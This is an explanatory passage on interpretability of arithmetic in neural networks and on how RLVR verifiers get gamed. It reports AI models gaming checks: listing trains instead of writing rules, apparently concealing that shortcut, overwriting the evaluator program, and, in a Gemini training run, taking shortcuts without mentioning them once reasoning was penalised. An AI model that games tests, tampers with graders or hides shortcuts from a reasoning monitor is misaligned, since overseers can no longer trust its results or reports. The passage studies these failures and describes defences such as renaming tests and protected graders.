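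Researchers can also disable a component by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Removing almost any active component may damage a network, so a good experiment compares the damage with that from removing the same number of other components. A swap gives stronger evidence because researchers can predict the particular new answer it should produce. But even a successful swap can mislead, as Campos and colleagues point out, because the inserted value may act through a route the model doesn't normally use.

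### From a table to an algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 95 + 59 is 154, which wraps around to 41. The main network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, much like program B. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other questions rose to nearly 100%.

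By then, the network was treating each number as an angle and adding the angles. To answer a + b, it gives each candidate answer c a score that is roughly a weighted sum of the terms

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every term equals 1 when c is the right answer. If the five terms count equally, 95 scores 5 for 36 + 59. The term with k = 14 hardly distinguishes 95 from 103, which it scores at 0.998. But the term with k = 35 gives 103 a score of −0.99, and its total is only about 1.4.

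When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, performance fell to chance. Removing all the others slightly improved it.

They also removed the five frequencies at different stages of training and tested the network on its training questions. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing them did more and more damage, although the intact network's performance hardly changed on either the training questions or the unseen ones. The network was already moving from stored answers to the algorithm, but its accuracy on unseen questions jumped only later, as a penalty on large weights cleared out the stored answers.

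An analysis can also miss an algorithm. Networks trained on modular multiplication had seemed much messier, apparently using every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to a mathematical tool designed for addition. A more suitable tool reveals that the network converts multiplication into the addition of exponents. On a seven-hour clock, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. An algorithm found in one network also may not carry over to another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites a finding that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

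### Many partial rules

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and the mechanism they learn looks less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activations of one component at a time with its activations from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". A component mattered if this made the original answer, 158, less likely or the other prompt's answer, 38, more likely. In the second half of Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the right answers.

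Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and made the numbers in that range more likely. Others responded to different features, such as an even first number. The model gets 158 from the combined small effects of many rules, none of which picks out that number alone. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule.

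They then disabled all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. On questions that fitted the rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, a larger drop than on other questions. The model still got most of them right, partly because other rules also supported the right answer. Disabling neurons from several rules that fitted a question lowered accuracy far more than disabling the same number from rules that didn't.

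The researchers also looked in one of the models, Pythia-6.9B, for an earlier mechanism that the rules might have replaced. They found none, even in the earliest saved version that was good at arithmetic, so they saw no sign of the switch that Nanda and colleagues had found.

The rules were poor predictors of which questions the model would get wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct answers with 50 incorrect ones and found that, on average, more rules applied to the questions the model got wrong, the opposite of what they had expected. The rules contributed only slightly more to the right answer when the model was correct. They may have predicted errors poorly partly because the researchers had located the circuit using only questions the model answered correctly.

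### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". Another path uses only the last digits. Since 6 + 9 = 15, the sum must end in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate can be fairly rough, since anything between 90 and 100 gives the same answer. Neither path carries a one, although Claude said it did.

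The last-digit component is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In one, a list of references, the model has to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the component for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The component also helped the model predict times in a table of astronomical measurements. A mechanism that works in such different settings is unlikely to depend on the wording of a standard addition question.

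### Between a table and an algorithm

Claude's method is hard to classify as either memorisation or an algorithm. It relies on a memorised table of last digits, but so does the school method. That table needs only 100 entries, one for each ordered pair of digits, and gives the last digit of any sum of whole numbers of any length. Program B's extended table of products is useless outside its range. The rule for results between 150 and 180 applies more widely than Program B's table but less widely than the table of last digits.

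Robust and brittle are therefore two ends of a scale, and a model with enough overlapping rules can be close to the robust end. Suppose nine rules apply to every question, each works or fails independently of the others, and the model is right if at least five work.

| How often each rule works | How often the model is right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 98.0% |
| 70% | 90.1% |
| 60% | 73.3% |
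| 50% | 50.0% |

If each rule works 90% of the time on three-digit numbers, a test of 500 such questions would hardly distinguish this model from one with an exact algorithm. The difference becomes obvious on longer numbers if each rule works only half the time there. Real rules probably don't fail independently. Several may stop working at the same point, such as the largest number common in training, which would make accuracy fall more abruptly.

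### The layers behind recalled answers

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* looks for the components behind Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains on contaminated benchmarks, such as MATH-500, after training with spurious rewards. It compares the model before and after this training, and treats questions whose answers went from wrong to right as leaked.

The researchers copied activations from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, and measured how much of the improvement this reproduced. Copying MLP activations reproduced more of it than copying those of attention heads. The effect remained large through layer 20 of 28 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Layer 20 was also where a simple classifier reading the model's activations best distinguished leaked questions from others. The researchers concluded that layers 18–20 trigger recall of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to the signal.

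To test this, they put the original MLP weights back into some layers of the trained model and measured its accuracy on the leaked questions.

| Model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 98% | 88% |
| Layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |
| Layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Original model | 78% | 50% |

Restoring layers 18–20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath, another mathematics benchmark. These layers matter, but much of the gain must come from elsewhere.

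The last row is odd because the original model was supposed to have got these questions wrong. If it can get 78% of them right, many of the earlier errors were probably due to chance or the prompt format, and some "leaked" questions may not involve memory.

The results on LiveMathBench, the uncontaminated comparison set, are also mixed. Accuracy on questions that went from wrong to right stayed at 70% whichever layers the researchers restored, which fits their account. But accuracy on questions the model had always got right was more sensitive to the changes. The researchers attribute this to differences between the two groups of questions. It could also mean that these layers do more than recall answers.

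In another experiment, the researchers scaled the activations of ten neurons in a layer up or down. In layer 18, turning them down lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 points, and turning them up raised it by 4.4. Neither change had a consistent effect on the clean benchmark. The researchers had chosen these neurons partly for promoting the right answer, so some of the gain may not depend on memorization.

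The most useful version for an examiner works on one question at a time. A classifier at layer 19 estimates whether a question is leaked, and the program halves the activations of 50 neurons only if the score is high. If a correct answer then becomes wrong, the researchers count the original answer as dependent on a shortcut. Of the 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, the program intervened on 79, and 19 of those answers became wrong. The other 60 stayed correct, so a high score alone doesn't show that an answer depended on memory.

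On four newer benchmarks, the program intervened on only 3 of 330 questions. That suggests few false alarms, but with so few interventions, the almost unchanged accuracy there is weak evidence that the intervention doesn't harm ordinary reasoning. The classifier may also partly recognise the style of MATH-500 questions. Halving 50 random neurons on the same 79 questions would be a useful comparison.

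Llama3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B showed neither signs of memorisation nor the pattern in the middle layers. Qwen3-8B showed contamination and some of the same internal signs, but copying its activations didn't produce the same pattern. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model behaved similarly to the larger one. Restoring layers 18–20 reduced its correct answers on 38 leaked questions from 15 (39.5%) to one (2.6%). The evidence therefore supports a mechanism in the Qwen2.5-Math models, not a general recall circuit.

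### Predicting failures under a shift

Several projects in 2026 tried to predict failures from internal signals. In the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, competitors receive a problem, a model that solved it, and a type of edit, and must predict whether the model will fail on most of the edited versions. The organisers tested two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A classifier based on the model's activations at the end of the question was right up to 58% of the time, and one based on the model's confidence while reasoning, up to 69%. The first result is barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, given its reported uncertainty of 7.5 points, and the second method doesn't trace a mechanism. The organisers scheduled a workshop on the results for 11 December 2026.

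Campos and colleagues studied models that judge whether a program is correct, and tried to predict when the verdict would be wrong. They first used swaps to find the part of the model's activations that controls the verdict, then trained a classifier on that part alone. They measured the classifier by AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct verdict higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

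For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the classifier still worked fairly well when trained on programs in one language and tested on another. It beat the model's own confidence by 0.09 and the best method without swaps by an average of 0.04. But no method was clearly best for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and none reliably predicted wrong verdicts on a different benchmark.

They also tried to predict whether the programs themselves were correct. These predictions carried over better between benchmarks, largely because the methods identified problems that the model often failed. The methods were much worse at picking out the correct program among several attempts at the same problem. A method that predicts failures may therefore have learned which questions are hard without detecting any shortcut.

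The strongest result comes from image classifiers. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) extracts a circuit for each class of object and compares circuits across different styles of picture. A model scores well if its circuit for dogs stays similar across styles and differs from its circuit for horses. If the average similarity is 0.75 for the same class and 0.25 for different classes, the score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

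Across 48 classifiers, the rankings by this score and by accuracy on unfamiliar styles had a correlation of 0.88. The best method that compared only activations reached 0.58. However, the classifiers included four quite different architectures, which may have made them easier to rank. Near-identical copies, like the 50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained, would be a harder test. The score also ranks whole models, so an examiner can't use it to predict which questions a model will fail.

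### Checking the explanation with new questions

According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most successful explanations concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Even these explanations are incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published only selected successes. They traced the steps in a simplified replacement for the model, built from 30 million features, and then tested the main steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. That model dates from October 2024, and newer models may do addition differently.

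The work is also demanding. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual effort to analyse a single-layer network. The AIMO organisers offer teams up to 10,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips and allow an hour on eight GPUs for each problem. Outsiders can't do this analysis on a closed model, because they don't have its weights.

An examiner who has an explanation still has to test it on new questions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that a method can succeed locally but fail in use because its evidence supports a different claim from the one being made. A swap on 36 + 59 shows what happens in that sum, but not what happens in other sums.

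The two-path explanation makes predictions that an examiner could check. If the estimate is too far off but the last digit is right, the model should answer 85 or 105. If the last-digit path fails, it should give a close answer with the wrong last digit, such as 93. The examiner could collect the model's wrong sums, see which kind of error is more common, and write new questions that are harder for the path that causes it. If the model gets those right, it probably has another way of adding that the traced circuit doesn't include.

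## Training against a verifier and designing one that rejects shortcuts

In RLVR, the verifier's marks change the model, whereas an examiner's marks leave program C unchanged. Training makes whatever produced the accepted answers more common. If a shortcut and a sound method can both produce the right answer, training more strongly reinforces the one that does so more often, which on hard questions is usually the shortcut.

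### How a reward selects a mechanism

Suppose a model in training answers hard multiplication questions with four options. In 99% of its attempts it multiplies, and it gets 40% of those right. In the other 1% it uses program C's trick of picking the most common digit in each column, which always gives the right answer. As a simplification, suppose each round of training multiplies each method's share by its success rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The ratio of trick attempts to multiplication attempts then grows by a factor of 1/0.4 = 2.5 each round.

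| Rounds of training | Share of attempts that use the trick | Score on the training questions | Score when the options no longer follow the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 41% | 40% |
| 5 | 50% | 70% | 33% |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 25% |

The verifier makes no mistakes here, but a developer who watched only the training score would see excellent progress while the model stopped multiplying. The score is no more reliable than it was when random rewards raised Qwen's results on a contaminated benchmark.

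The trick spreads faster on harder questions. If the model multiplied correctly only 10% of the time, it would be using the trick in more than half of its attempts after two rounds. If it multiplied correctly 95% of the time, reaching that point would take about 90 rounds.

GRPO, the training method described earlier, produces a similar effect within a single group of answers. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question. One uses the trick and is right, and seven multiply, of which three are right. Four of the eight marks are 1 and four are 0, so the average and standard deviation are both 0.5. GRPO subtracts the average from each mark and divides by the standard deviation, which gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The trick therefore gets +1, while the seven multiplications average (3 − 4)/7, or about −0.14.

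The table doesn't account for the model getting better at multiplying, which may happen because GRPO also reinforces the three correct multiplications. Improvement shrinks the trick's advantage but can't reverse it, since no method is right more than 100% of the time. Once nearly every attempt earns the reward, the marks within a group are all the same, and the model has nothing more to learn from them. The model also can't be rewarded for a trick it never tries.

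### Which patterns spread

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues planted flaws in a verifier to test which patterns training amplifies. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In some runs the verifier accepted any response that contained a chosen word, even if the answer was wrong.

The choice of word made a large difference to final accuracy, which Gupta and Joshi give as 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. With "Certainly", the model learned to open with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. With "python", it wrote something like a Python program and made up the output, giving −33.05 for the sum above instead of 79.637.

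Egashira and colleagues explain the results by how often a pattern appears at the start of training and by its "conditional advantage", the average GRPO score, under a correct verifier, of the responses that contain it. If two of four responses are right, each right response scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1. If "python" appears in one right response and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or about −0.33. Patterns with a negative value led to collapse if they were common and died out if they were rare. Patterns with a positive value tended to spread even if they were rare at first, and accuracy levelled off below its normal peak.

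Program C's trick always gives the right answer on the training questions, so its conditional advantage is as high as possible. By this account, the trick can spread even if it is rare at first. Its spread would not cause the collapse in accuracy that might alert a developer to "python".

The verifier's overall error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of how well training would go. One verifier accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. Another accepted them on only one side, so it made fewer mistakes at first, but training with it went worse, apparently because it pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

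The medical image questions that Zafar and colleagues used contained a shortcut that nobody had planted. Their image-trained model learned from the PMC-VQA dataset. On 100 PMC-VQA questions, the table compares it with their text-trained model and with the same model before any medical training.

| Model | Correct image | Grey image | Random other image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 50% | 29% | 25% |
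| RLVR on text questions | 44% | 30% | 25% |
| RLVR on PMC-VQA | 57% | 48% | 44% |

Training on PMC-VQA raised accuracy by 7 points with the correct image and by 19 points with a grey or wrong one. In a sample of 100, a 7-point gain could easily be chance, but a 19-point gain would be unusual. General medical knowledge doesn't seem to explain the larger gain, because the version trained on text questions didn't show it. On the three other datasets, the PMC-VQA version also did no better than the untrained model when given a grey image. It most likely learned cues specific to PMC-VQA, or remembered some questions if the test and training sets overlapped.

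### Lists instead of rules

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a shortcut that earns rewards. Models received descriptions of trains, some going east and some west, and had to write a logical rule that sorts them by direction. In a minimal example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A suitable rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car.

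The model writes its rule as a short program. The usual checker runs the program on the given trains and accepts the rule if it labels every eastbound train, and no westbound one, as eastbound. But a program that just states "train0 goes east" also passes, even though it would be useless for a new train and the task explicitly asks for a rule based on the trains' attributes.

Helff and colleagues found two versions of this shortcut. Sometimes the model openly listed the eastbound trains. In other cases it wrote something that looked like a rule but named particular cars, such as "a train goes east if it has car0_1, or car1_1", and so on. They suggest that training may have pushed models to conceal the shortcut. The form alone isn't enough to show this, since a model may write a list as a rule because the task requires one.

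Their method, isomorphic perturbation testing, exposes both versions by renaming the trains and cars while keeping the same attributes and directions. If train0 becomes t1 and its red car becomes c1, the rule about red cars still works, but "train0 goes east" now refers to a train that doesn't exist. An answer that passes with the original names and fails with the new ones counts as a shortcut. The examiner runs the same answer twice and needs no access to the model's weights or reasoning.

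Each model attempted 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty. The eight models without RLVR never used the shortcut. GPT-5-mini used it 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high. Across all models, Helff and colleagues counted 40 cases in the easier ten levels and 458 in the harder ten. (Some of these totals differ by one from those in their table.)

On the 250 hardest tasks, counting shortcuts as correct would have reversed the ranking of OpenAI's three GPT-5 reasoning models. The last column gives the score under the usual checker, which counts both shortcuts and genuine solutions.

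| Model | Solved with a rule that survives renaming | Shortcut | Score under the usual checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | less than 1% | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the three models, accounts for 368 of the roughly 500 shortcuts, so the totals by difficulty mostly reflect that model. But GPT-5-mini shows the same trend, and took 59 of its shortcuts at high effort on the hardest quarter of the tasks.

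GPT-5-mini's extra reasoning went mostly towards solving the task, though Helff and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning may go towards exploiting the verifier instead. Between low and high effort, the share of tasks it solved with a real rule rose from about 55% to 80%. That is an increase of about 250 tasks, roughly three times the number of shortcuts.

The link with RLVR is also less clear than the counts suggest. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained its models, so Helff and colleagues had to presume which of them had RLVR. Two open models that did have it, OLMo-3 7B and OLMo-3 32B, never used the shortcut, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more RLVR, used it 13 times. Three of the eight models without RLVR were Ministral models, and only about half of their answers were valid programs, so they had fewer chances to pass with or without the shortcut. GPT-4o is more convincing evidence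 for the link. All its programs were valid and it solved almost none of the hard tasks, so it could have gained a lot by listing trains, but it never did.

### The same training with two checkers

To test whether the checker causes the shortcut, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the train tasks. With all else equal, the usual checker rewarded one copy, and a checker that renamed the trains rewarded the other. Each run lasted about 500 steps and took about 48 hours on 64 H100 chips.

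The researchers measured both rewards throughout, each out of a maximum of 10. In the run with the usual checker, the two rewards rose together until about step 250. The usual reward then kept rising while the reward with renamed trains levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points. In the run with renaming, the two rewards stayed almost equal from start to finish.

This is much stronger evidence than the comparison between models, because only the checker differed. But the experiment had one run per checker, on one small model and one family of tasks. Helff and colleagues leave open whether the same thing happens in mathematics or with larger models.

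### When the answer can run on new cases

Renaming worked because the model's answer was a program. A verifier can likewise test any answer that is a rule, a formula or a piece of code by running it on cases the model hasn't seen. If a model submitted program B's table of 100 products as its answer to "write a program that multiplies", a verifier could test it on 46 × 73 and reject it.

This repair takes little computing because the model answers only once and the program to run is short. But someone has to write a generator that makes new cases with known answers. That is easy for the trains, where a hidden rule determines the directions, but can be hard for a medical guideline or a large piece of software.

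Testing on renamed cases catches only answers that depend on names. A model could still list the trains by description, for example "a red car and two short cars, or a blue car with three wheels", and the list would still work because renaming doesn't change those attributes. Testing on fresh trains would catch it. If a list or a wrong rule agrees with the hidden rule on 90% of fresh trains, a test on 30 of them has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of exposing it.

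But fresh cases can also lead a verifier to reject a sensible answer. Suppose a question shows one red train going east and one blue train going west. A solver could reasonably conclude that all trains without a blue car go east. The verifier may then reject that rule because a new green train goes west, even though the rule fits both examples in the question. The question needs enough examples to exclude every simple rule except the intended one.

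If Lean accepts a proof about all whole numbers, there are no further cases to try, but the statement it proves can still be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five sets of formal problems, which found that some statements had nothing to prove and others were impossible to prove. A verifier may therefore reward a valid proof of something other than the intended problem.

### When the answer is a single value

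The number 1,776 can't be run on other inputs, so a verifier that receives only this number can't determine what the model would have answered for 46 × 73. The developer has to query the model again with that problem.

One option is to ask several versions of a question and reward the model only if it gets all of them right. In the two-method example, suppose the wrong options in the new versions don't follow the old pattern, so the trick does no better than guessing. The table assumes the model's results on different versions are independent.

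| Versions the model must get right | Multiplication earns the reward | The trick earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 40% | 100% |
| Original and 1 new version | 16% | 25% |
| Original and 2 new versions | 6.4% | 6.3% |
| Original and 3 new versions | 2.6% | 1.6% |

With one new version, the trick still earns more reward than multiplication. Multiplication earns clearly more only with three new versions, and the model then earns a reward so rarely that it would learn slowly. In practice, a model that can multiply one pair of numbers can probably multiply a similar pair, so its results would not be independent and the real figures for multiplication would be better than these. Open questions also help, because without options to guess from, the trick hardly ever earns the reward twice.

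Leaving the original out and rewarding only the new versions is simpler. Multiplication is then rewarded 40% of the time and the trick 25%, so training works against the trick from the start. This also takes one answer per question instead of four. The closest evidence for this approach comes from Mondorf and colleagues, who improved robustness by training on versions of template problems.

Either way, the developer has to change what the shortcut depends on. If the new versions have new factors but the same kind of options, program C's trick still earns every reward and spreads exactly as before. A model can also learn the 100 formulas behind 100 templates, as in the section on surface details.

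There is less evidence for rewarding a model only when it answers every version of a question correctly. Gupta and Joshi compare ten families of repair, and none uses this reward. They do cover a related method that needs no answer key, in which the model answers the same question many times and the most common answer counts as correct. This can work for small sets of questions, but in one longer run the accuracy of the reward fell from about 80% to 48% within some 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising. A model's answers can be consistent but wrong. LLaVA-Med, for example, would have been perfectly consistent because it answered "yes" to every question about X-rays. Each version therefore needs its own answer key, and some versions should have a different right answer.

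If the better check takes too many resources to use all the time, a developer can use it for part of the training. Egashira and colleagues alternated their flawed verifier with a correct one. Using the correct one in every tenth step mostly repaired the runs that had levelled off, but "python" still caused a collapse unless every second step used it. Even then, the models usually kept producing the rewarded pattern while learning to do the arithmetic properly, so this approach can preserve a sound method without removing the shortcut.

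### More tests for programs

Developers run answers on new cases most often in code, because they already have unit tests. Adding tests the model can't see should make it harder for a program that works only on particular inputs to pass.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of this on training. It compared the original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, with a much larger set of extra tests. The extra tests rejected about 15% of the untrained model's programs that the original tests had accepted, but only about half of the rejected programs were wrong. Zhang then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with each set of tests, using the same tasks and five random seeds.

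The original tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points relative to the model's ability. Better tests made the reward more accurate, but they barely improved the model. On tasks outside the training set, the versions trained with the original and better tests differed by only 0.2 points.

This seems to conflict with the train experiment, where a weak checker changed what the model learned. A likely reason for the difference is that a list of trains passes on every task, so each reward reinforces the same behavior. The MBPP tests accept a different wrong program for each task, so a mistake that passes on one task usually earns no reward on the next. Zhang's model was also small, and a stronger one might have found a trick that worked on every task.

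Writing good tests takes work. According to Gupta and Joshi, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to repair software tasks were defective and rejected the correct fix. A process that ran each new test before accepting it repaired 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60. Developers can save effort by repairing the weakest sets of tests first. In Zhang's study, repairing the 18 weakest removed about half of the wrongly accepted programs.

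Adding tests doesn't help if the model can change them, so protecting the evaluator is a separate job from improving the tests. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. By the end of training, it did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the tasks. On a set of tool-use tasks, tighter controls on the grader cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate.

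Extra tests also would not detect a remembered solution. The Django fix that GPT-5.2 apparently recalled was correct, so it should pass any fair test of that bug.

### Rewards for the steps

A developer can reward the working as well as the answer. This seems useful when the answer is a single value, because a grader may detect a missing derivation without querying the model again. Grading the working takes at least one extra model call per solution, and often one per step.

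The main weakness is that training will find solutions that the grader accepts. The panel from the section on written solutions caught 61% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. If the model lost its reward whenever the panel flagged a solution, the trick in the example would earn the reward 39% of the time and multiplication 0.4 × 0.83, or 33%, so the trick would still spread, but more slowly. The panel's error rates would also change, because the shortcuts it missed would earn rewards and become more common.

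Experiments with trained step graders support the same conclusion. In one cited by Gupta and Joshi, a model improved its score from a grader, but rephrasing the solutions without changing their content erased 43% of the gain. In another, a small model trained with a step grader's score as its main reward fell from 71% to 31% on grade-school mathematics problems. The researchers avoided this drop by using the grader only on questions where every attempt had failed. A correct answer then always earned the reward, so the grader couldn't steer the model away from correct answers, even those reached by a shortcut.

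### A penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also penalized the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage from that report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

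During training, terms related to reward hacking (earning a reward by a shortcut or loophole) became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features typical of hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

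If the 26% rise is in the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it discussed fell only from about 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would then come from the model using fewer such words rather than taking fewer shortcuts.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the silence. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, and counting words is a crude measure of what a model admits. Models can also stay silent without a penalty, as those that Wang and colleagues trained with planted loopholes did.

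Google gives the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Developers can still penalise shortcuts they detect in the answer. A model that lists trains can't pass the renaming check by describing its method differently, because the checker never reads the description. To pass, the model has to submit a program that works without the old names.
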